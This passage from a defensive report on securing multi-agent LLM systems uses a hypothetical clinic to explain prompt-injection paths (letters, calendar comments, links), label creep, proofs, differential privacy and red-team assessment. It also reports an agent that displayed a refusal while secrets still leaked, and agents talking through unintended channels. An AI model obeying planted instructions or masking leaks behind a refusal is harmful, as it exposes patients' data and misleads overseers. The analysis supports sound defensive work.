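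The policies use a logic that can express time. One requires agents to have done a patient lookup in the 3,600 seconds before they send a patient a text message, so that nobody relies on old data.

The researchers tested Maris on a hospital system that finds patients for screening and writes to them. A data analyst agent and an outreach agent need names and phone numbers, but the supervisor and epidemiologist agents do not. In 20 tasks with GPT-4o-mini without Maris, patient data reached a compromised epidemiologist agent 80% of the time when it only listened and 75% when it also sent malicious requests. With Maris, the rate was 0% in both cases, and the system still completed every task. Across three test systems, Maris increased the total running time by 1.1% to 9.3%.

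Maris's formal guarantee concerns the log. An action that the monitor sees and translates correctly won't take effect if it would violate a policy set to block violations. Users have to trust the monitor, the translation, the clock and the computer they run on. They also have to trust that the policy means what they intended, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

The 3,600-second policy, for example, requires that some patient search happened within the past hour, but not that the search returned the patients who now get messages. A search for people with diabetes at 9:30 would therefore permit messages at 10:00 to a list of heart patients from last month. MonPoly would check the formula correctly, but the hospital would still use old data. Fields can also hold unexpected contents. One message type has a text field for a task number, and a compromised data analyst might be able to put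 a phone number there.

Writing such formulas takes expertise, so Cui and colleagues had GPT-4o generate two policies from plain descriptions, ten times each. All 20 versions caught the test violations, but one also blocked legitimate work because it was missing quotation marks. The tests would have revealed the weakness in the 3,600-second policy only if someone had tried an old list.

### When restrictive labels spread

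Labels tend to become more restrictive as agents exchange messages, a problem known as label creep. After the coordinator has handled one diagnosis, everything it writes may carry the diagnosis's label, including a request to change the opening hours. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep for different arrangements of agents, without using language models. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted the calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had received some.

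With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the share was about 5 percentage points higher in a star than when agents could contact each other directly, and 3 points higher in a ring. A mesh did as well as the ideal arrangement. The star did badly because its orchestrator handles everyone's messages and collects their labels. Studying how infections spread would lead a designer to the opposite ranking, since a mesh gives an infection the most routes. A mesh also has the most links to monitor, with 10 for five agents and 190 for 20.

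Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, but no arrangement solved the problem. The simulation counted calls that a strict policy might block, not failed tasks, so these figures can't predict how much less work a clinic would get done.

Several systems from 2026 address this problem or the earlier ones:

- *APPA* (2026) is about what to do after a block. An agent that has read something too secret to send can't fix this by reading more, so it needs an explicit ruling on that message or a permitted change to the data's label. The paper proves that no inadequately authorised message goes out without such a ruling. An agent can also do risky reading in a separate branch, which keeps the label of the main conversation unchanged.
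- *SPA* applies information flow control to agents that persist from one request to the next. At the clinic, the label on a letter would have to stay attached to any text that an agent copied into a case note.
- *CaMeLoT* adds checks on a CaMeL program before it runs. These include liveness, the property that something required eventually happens, such as the patient receiving a date.
- *SafeFlow* (2026) traces paths from untrusted sources to risky actions across several agents. Its rules are fixed, but language models help to reconstruct the path, and the result can vary between runs. The same attack might therefore be visible in one run and missing from the next, so fixed rules alone don't give a guarantee.

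### Machine-checked proofs

Garby and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, which uses software to check every step for mistakes. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation passes it on. Their main theorem proves a form of noninterference for any program in the language, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. The theorem doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from whether a program finishes.

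A program can relax the rules only through a visible command, which makes the exceptions easy to find and review. A second theorem shows that treating untrusted data as trusted doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. The proofs apply directly to the software that calls the language model, so there is no separate, unverified version where a programmer could introduce a gap.

An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. An attack can succeed in the benchmark without contradicting the theorem, which covers flows that the labels forbid, not every outcome the benchmark's designers considered harmful.

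These proofs cover the software that runs an agent, while protocol verification covers the rules by which separate parties exchange messages. Protocol verification tries to prove that a property holds for every sequence of messages the rules allow, usually with an attacker who can read, delay, repeat and forge them. For an agent protocol such as A2A, one such property is that an agent releases data only in response to a request that belongs to the task. The follow-up attack described by Li and colleagues, in which a translation service asks for a patient's file, would violate this property. A successful proof would rule out that attack under the stated rules, but it wouldn't stop a language model from misusing data it had received properly.

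### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a system releases. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · Pr(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

At ε = 1, changing one patient's record can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely. If the clinic makes five such releases about the same people, the factors multiply:

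e¹ · e¹ · e¹ · e¹ · e¹ = e⁵ ≈ 148.

The total bound is therefore ε = 5. This rule is called basic composition, and it holds even if an attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answer.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that Ms Keller has a heart rhythm disorder, or odds of 1 to 9. If the other patients' records reveal nothing about hers, one release at ε = 1 can raise the odds to at most 2.7 to 9, or 23%. Five such releases could raise them to 148 to 9, or 94%. These are worst cases, and the real releases might reveal much less. But a system with several agents has to track all releases together, because if five agents each stay within a limit of 1 but track only their own releases, an attacker who asks all of them can reach a total ε of 5.

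A common way to release a count is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. To keep the total ε for five releases at 1, the clinic could use ε = 0.2 for each, which would give the noise an average size of 5. That would make little difference to a count of 4,000 patients, but it would make a count of four useless.

Differential privacy suits statistics about many patients, such as a monthly report on waiting times. It can't determine which agent may read Ms Keller's record. The mail agent needs her exact address, and no amount of noise would make the address both private and usable. The exact answers about booking 4711, which together revealed a diagnosis, wouldn't satisfy the definition of differential privacy for any finite ε. Access rules and labels determine whether the scheduling agent may see a diagnosis.

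### Signed permissions

When the coordinator passes on part of the receptionist's authority, it can attach a delegation token, a signed statement of what the recipient may do. The clinic's token might let the mail agent write to Ms Keller and her family doctor about Thursday's appointment, and expire at 6 p.m. The mail program can check who signed the token, whether it has expired and whether an address is on the token's list, which would stop the copy to the second address.

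The signature proves who granted the authority, but it doesn't prove that a later request serves the original purpose. An email to the family doctor with the complete file attached would have a valid token, a permitted recipient and the right date in its first line. To reject it, the software would need a rule about attachments or labels on the file, because somebody has to interpret the phrase "about Thursday's appointment".

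Yang and colleagues mention two designs that try to keep a permission attached to its purpose. Agentic JWT ties the permission to the user's intent and the workflow's steps, and SentinelAgent checks intent along a chain of delegations. Yang and colleagues consider preserving that intent when agents rephrase a task an open problem. Authority is also difficult to withdraw once it has spread. The clinic can cancel the mail agent's token at noon, but that won't remove a copy of the file that another agent saved at 11:50.

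## Why a passed assessment is not a guarantee, and how to combine the two

Suppose the clinic's supplier has proved a rule about outgoing mail, and testers have sent 300 malicious letters without success. Both results could be correct and a patient's file could still reach a stranger, because neither result covers everything that can happen at the clinic.

### How a passed assessment can mislead

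The simplest gap is an attack that nobody tried. If all 300 letters were typed, the result doesn't cover a scanned fax with the instruction in the image, and testing another 3,000 typed letters wouldn't change that.

Testers can also miss an attack path. Patients who cancel an appointment online can leave a comment, which appears in the calendar's free-text field. The scheduling agent reads that comment, so an attacker could plant an instruction in it without writing a letter.

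Results also go out of date. If a provider replaces the model behind the records agent in March, or someone adds a translation agent, a test from January no longer describes the current system. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) list staleness as one of three core problems with security benchmarks for agents, along with weaknesses in the benchmarks and uncertainty at run time.

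Finally, testers can count the wrong event. They might record a pass because the coordinator replied that it couldn't share the file, even though the records agent had already pasted the file into the case note. Something similar happened in a case study in *Agent Security Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Testers gave a sample access key to OpenClaw, an agent that can run programs on its user's computer. The screen showed a refusal, but the sensitive fields still entered the network traffic and the model's context.

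### How a proof can fail to protect

Suppose the supplier has proved that the mail program never sends data from a patient's file to an unapproved address. Data can still leak in at least four ways:

- *False assumption.* The proof assumes that attackers can't change the list of approved addresses. But the records agent copies new contact details from letters into patients' records, and the mail program takes its list from there. The attacker's letter only has to announce a change of address.
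- *Incomplete policy.* The rule restricts addresses but doesn't link them to patients. The mail agent can send Ms Keller's file to another patient's family doctor, whose address is on the list.
- *Faulty implementation.* The design compares whole addresses, but the finished program compares only the first 20 characters. The attacker registers an address that begins like the family doctor's.
- *Channel outside the model.* The proof covers only email. The document tool opens links, so a deceived agent can have it open one that contains a diagnosis, and the attacker's server records the request.

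A system diagram with a missing route is often the cause of both untested paths and channels outside the model. If the supplier gives that diagram to both the testers and the people writing the proof, they will all overlook the route, and their agreement will add little assurance. Testers are more useful if they attack the proof's assumptions directly, for example by trying to change the address list, send mail without the mail program, or submit almost identical addresses. If any of these works, the guarantee doesn't apply, even if no patient data has leaked yet.

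### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Suppose a clinic has a records agent that can't send mail and a mail agent that can't open patient files. Even if someone proves that both restrictions hold, a patient file could still leak, because the records agent can pass it to the mail agent.

A better method is to state what each agent assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The guarantees can be combined only if each agent's assumptions follow from the guarantees of the others. At the clinic, the records agent guarantees that its reports match the letter. The coordinator guarantees that it requests only what a booking needs, assuming the reports are true. If a letter falsely says that acknowledgements need the complete file, an accurate report of it meets the records agent's guarantee but not the coordinator's assumption. Both agents can then do their jobs as specified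 and the file still goes out. Yang and colleagues cite a related result from *Lying with Truths*, in which individually truthful reports led a group to a misleading conclusion.

### Why blocking one path leaves others open

Suppose the clinic adds a filter on the reports the records agent sends to the coordinator. The table compares this filter with a correctly working check in the mail program.

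| Route by which a file can leave | Filter on reports | Check in the mail program |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent, coordinator, mail agent | Stops some attacks | Blocked |
| Records agent, case note, mail agent | No effect | Blocked |
| Records agent, case note, rented scheduling agent, supplier's computers | No effect | No effect |
| Document tool opens a link | No effect | No effect |

Yang and colleagues call the missing property "path closure". A set of checks closes off a harmful outcome only if every path from the attacker to that outcome contains at least one check that reliably stops the attack. The mail check closes two of the four paths. To close the other two, the clinic could remove medical details from the notes that the scheduling agent reads and prevent the document tool from opening links.

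A test on one route can therefore overstate a defence's value. If the filter cuts attackers' success rate on the route it covers from 9% to 1%, an attacker who learns of the filter can switch to the case note, where the rate hasn't changed.

### Why stopping an attack does not undo it

Suppose the malicious letter arrives on Monday and staff delete it on Wednesday. Deleting it does not remove the false rule that the records agent has already copied into the case note, the token for sending complete files that the coordinator has given the mail agent, or the second address that the mail agent has saved as a contact.

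Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish containment, which stops an attack from spreading, from recovery. To recover, the clinic has to find everything that came from the attack, revoke the authority it created, repair stored data, and verify that the system is secure again. Researchers test recovery less directly than prevention.

Restoring Sunday's backup would remove the false rule, but also the penicillin allergy that a nurse entered on Tuesday. To remove only the false rule, the clinic needs a record of where each entry came from (its provenance), and it has to start keeping this record before an attack.

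### Five questions about a defence

Yang and colleagues describe defences by their target path, what they observe, how they intervene, what they trust, and what recovery remains possible. For the mail check, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which path does it block? | Patient data leaving by email for an unapproved address |
| What information does it have? | The message, its recipients and the labels on its data, but not the agents' earlier conversation |
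| When can it intervene? | Before the message leaves |
| What must remain trustworthy? | The program, the labels and the address list, with no other way to send mail |
| What can staff do if it fails? | Close the gap, tell the patient and look for further copies, but not recall the email |

A monitor that reads every agent's log would have more information about what caused a leak. But if it reviews the logs overnight, it can report a leak but not prevent it, and it needs access to far more patient data than the mail check does.

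### An assessment of the clinic, step by step

The clinic's figures in this assessment are invented.

The assessors begin with the threat model. He and colleagues describe an attack as an optimisation problem:

max over *S* in Θ of Evaluator(*system*, *Q*, *G*).

Here *S* is the component under attack, Θ is the set of changes the attacker can make to it, *Q* is the user's request, and *G* is the attacker's goal. The formula requires the assessors to define what counts as a successful attack, but it doesn't find attacks. At the clinic, Θ contains every letter an outsider could write, *Q* is the receptionist's request for a booking, and *G* is to get patient data to an outsider. The evaluator is software that checks all outgoing data and returns 1 if the attacker has achieved *G* and 0 otherwise. The assessors write a separate threat model for a compromised scheduling agent.

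Next, they map the paths by comparing the supplier's diagram with two weeks of records from the running system. They check the records because agents can communicate through channels that no designer intended, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face breach. The comparison reveals one such channel, the comments in the calendar.

They then turn the map into an attack graph, which shows how one step of an attack makes the next possible. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, adapted MulVAL, a program that builds such graphs for computer networks from facts and rules. A simplified rule for the clinic might be:

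fileLeaves ← deceived(records), reportsTo(records, coordinator), orders(coordinator, mail), unchecked(mail).

The conclusion on the left is true if every condition on the right is true. The software applies all the rules to the known facts and shows every chain of steps that ends in harm. If the clinic adds a mail check, the assessors delete the fact "unchecked(mail)" and rerun the software to see which routes remain.

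Gandhi and colleagues tried this on a trip planner and on an email system much like the clinic's. In the email system, an orchestrator directed agents that fetched, categorised, prioritised and answered messages, all running on GPT-4o-mini. An attacker's first email got the system to reply with one agent's instructions. A second email got it to search the inbox for confidential messages and send back excerpts. ATAG's graph included both attacks, but the researchers had written rules for exactly these two, so the result doesn't show that ATAG can find unknown attacks.

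Their rule for data theft also requires the attacker to have stolen the instructions first. If the clinic used this rule and prevented only the theft of instructions, data theft would also disappear from its graph, although an attacker who guessed well could skip the first step.

ATAG's risk scores need even more caution. The program multiplies the scores of all the conditions for a step, so it can count the same event several times. If the initial injection has a 50% chance of success and every later step always works, the data theft also has a 50% chance. But ATAG's published rules count the injection four times, which gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The clinic should therefore use the graph to find attack routes, then measure their success rates separately.

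For the single-agent comparison, the assessors turn off the mail check, which would hide differences between the systems. They run 200 letters through the clinic's four agents and through one agent with all the same tools. Six letters cause a leak only with four agents, and one causes a leak only with the single agent. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, each of these seven letters would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

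2 × (1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 12.5%.

The clinic has some evidence that the handovers add risk, but not enough to justify replacing the system.

The adaptive tests use the complete system with every defence on. Since real attackers choose their best letter, the assessors count campaigns instead of letters. In each campaign, a tester who knows the defences spends a week attacking a copy of the system and then sends up to 100 letters to a test installation. If 60 independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on a campaign's chance of success is about 4.9%. Counting the 6,000 letters separately would give a much lower bound, but only for an average letter. Sixty campaigns are expensive. Running one automated search 60 times is a poor substitute, because every run may miss the same attacks.

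During the campaigns, the assessors monitor ten channels: the seven in El Yagoubi and colleagues' privacy test, the calendar's free-text field, requests to outside links, and data sent to the scheduling agent's supplier. They report unnecessary sharing inside the clinic separately from disclosure to outsiders. For the main result, they count a campaign as successful if data reaches an outsider through any of the ten channels, so they need only one bound. If they gave a separate 95% bound for each channel, the chance that at least one was too low could be as high as 50%. Using 99.5% bounds would reduce that maximum to 5% but raise the bound for a channel without leaks from 4.9% to 8.5%.

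For the recovery test, the assessors plant 20 harmless instructions with unique markers and let the system work for a week. Staff then clean up as they would after a real attack. A search finds no markers, but when the assessors simulate follow-up appointments, two of the instructions still affect what an agent does. The search missed these two because the agents had paraphrased them.

The assessors' report lists the versions of all models and software, the threat models, the path map, the attempts and successes, the share of ordinary bookings that the system completed, and the two recovery failures. In their IETF draft, Han, Chen and colleagues recommend publishing an evaluation's target, environment and boundaries with its score, because readers may otherwise take the score as proof of absolute security or apply it to every version of a product.

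### A claim that combines both kinds of evidence

The clinic could then make a claim in two parts:

1. *Proved:* no email containing data from a patient's file leaves for an address that staff have not approved for that patient. This assumes that all mail passes through the mail program, that the program matches its design, that labels stay attached to everything derived from a file, and that only staff can change the address list.
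2. *Measured:* for an outside attacker comparable to the testers, who sends up to 100 letters, the chance of causing a disclosure through the ten channels within 30 days is at most 4.9%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the assessors watched each campaign for 30 days.

The proof is still useful even though the tests also counted leaks by email. As long as its assumptions hold, it covers attackers unlike the testers and any number of letters, and it still applies after a model update.

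| Change | Proved rule | Measured bound |
|---|---|---|
| A provider replaces an agent's model | Still applies | Void |
| A new agent joins and can send mail only through the mail program | Still applies | Void |
| An attacker sends 1,000 letters or controls the scheduling agent | Still applies | Doesn't cover this |
| The supplier updates the mail program | Void until someone checks the proof again | Void |
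| The records agent gains permission to change the address list | Void | Void |

The proof doesn't make the risk from email zero, because an assumption may be false. If δ is the probability that one is, and *r* is the probability of a leak through the other channels, then

probability of any leak ≤ δ + *r*.

The proof gives no value for δ. The clinic can reduce δ by having testers attack the assumptions and by running a daily automated check that no other program can send mail.

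### What laws and standards ask for

As of October 2026, none of the four main official or semi-official schemes requires a formal proof. The IETF draft includes scored tests for multi-agent systems, but they are voluntary.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It has no separate rule for multi-agent systems and doesn't specify how to test them. The requirement doesn't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems. The date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. A system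 that only books appointments may not count as high-risk. If the clinic's agents also decide how urgent a referral is, the software might count as a medical device, and the August 2028 date would apply.

NIST is planning security controls that will cover multi-agent systems and address risks to training, deployment and outputs, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). Because these controls are still only planned, they don't require anyone to test or prove anything.

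OWASP, a nonprofit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes voluntary guidance on the top ten risks for agentic applications and on threat modelling for multi-agent systems. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's agentic security initiative came first with 65.3% coverage. They also state that no framework covers a majority of any threat category. The two statements can't both be true if they use the same measure, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all threats must cover that share or more of at least one category. The 65.3% may be a share of the available points on their three-point scale, so it's safer to use the ranking than the percentage. Data leakage, the clinic's main concern, was one of the two categories the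 frameworks covered worst.

The IETF draft is the most specific of the four. In its multi-agent tests, testers plant a false conclusion in a shared knowledge base, write instructions for collusion into shared memory, add a faulty agent to see whether others fail too, and try to connect an agent with a forged identity. Han and colleagues at China Mobile submitted the draft in July 2026. It expires in January 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it, and under IETF rules it can be cited only as work in progress.

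The IETF draft's score out of 100 is a weighted average of 55 pass rates. With equal weights, a system that failed every privacy test and passed everything else would score 98.9. The draft guards against this by excluding systems with medium-risk or high-risk defects from its lowest risk level, so a buyer should ask for the list of defects as well as the score. In the draft's second case study, an agent platform called Hermes scored 100 on the tests for collusion and for the spread of false conclusions but 0 on indirect injection, so those multi-agent scores would not show its weakness to a malicious letter.

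### Limits first or tests first

Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025), a workshop report, calls for "security-first" design, including a common reference architecture to help developers reduce what attackers can reach. He et al. put more weight on a comprehensive analysis of vulnerabilities, because earlier studies examined only a few components and attacker goals. The two positions differ mainly in emphasis, since the workshop report also calls for methodical evaluation, and He et al. also want systems that can enforce security. But the difference matters to a clinic with a limited budget, which has to decide what to do first.

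The best reason to start with enforceable limits is that they can stop attacks nobody has thought of. Defences that pass fixed tests can still fail against adaptive attacks, as Nasr and colleagues found. Limits also reduce the testing needed after each model update, because some harms remain impossible whatever the new model does.

The argument for starting with broad testing is that useful policies are hard to write. The clinic needs exceptions so that letters can still lead to appointments, and each exception gives an attacker something to exploit. Strict rules can also prevent ordinary work, as Costa and colleagues found with FIDES. A policy can only prohibit harms that somebody has anticipated, while a tester may find problems nobody expected, such as patients' comments reaching the scheduling agent.

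The choice between limits and testing depends on how many of the serious harms come from a few actions that simple rules can control. A limit should come first for sending a patient's file, because the clinic can't reverse that action and staff can state the rule in one sentence. No list of permitted answers would capture the medical judgement needed to decide whether three weeks of palpitations make a referral urgent, so the clinic has to test that decision broadly and have a doctor review it. Mapping the paths should come before both, because the clinic can't choose the right limits until it knows which actions its agents can take.
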